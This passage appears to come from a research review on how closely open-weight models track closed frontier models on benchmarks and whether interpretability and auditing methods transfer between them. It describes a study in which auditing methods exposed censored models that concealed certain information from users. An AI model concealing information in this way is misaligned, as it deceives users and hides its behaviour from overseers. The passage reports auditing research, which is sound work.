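Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on another index at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. According to Willison, no open-weight model had come so close to the best closed models on that index before.

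These estimates may understate the gap. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which may explain the difference. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

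Two models that are close in ability may still work differently inside. Nanda replicated Claude's core J-lens results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but suspects that some of the finer details in Anthropic's paper may not generalise between models. The models with the most tools are also not the ones closest to the frontier. Public NLAs and activation oracles cover models of up to about 70 billion parameters, so an experiment that needs one of them usually has to use a much weaker model than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

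The censorship study supports both views. Methods that Casademunt and colleagues developed on two fairly small Qwen models worked on three much larger models, two of them from other developers. The researchers take this as evidence that the methods will be useful for auditing future frontier models, but they acknowledge that the censorship may have been weakly trained and easy to bypass. All five models came from Chinese developers and concealed the same kind of information, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether the methods would work on a closed model such as Claude that concealed a different kind of information.

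Open models are therefore more reliable for testing a method than for drawing conclusions about a particular closed model. If an NLA produces false details about Gemma, researchers have good reason to check for the same fault on Claude. But a failure to find rhyme planning in Qwen is little reason to doubt the evidence for it in Claude.
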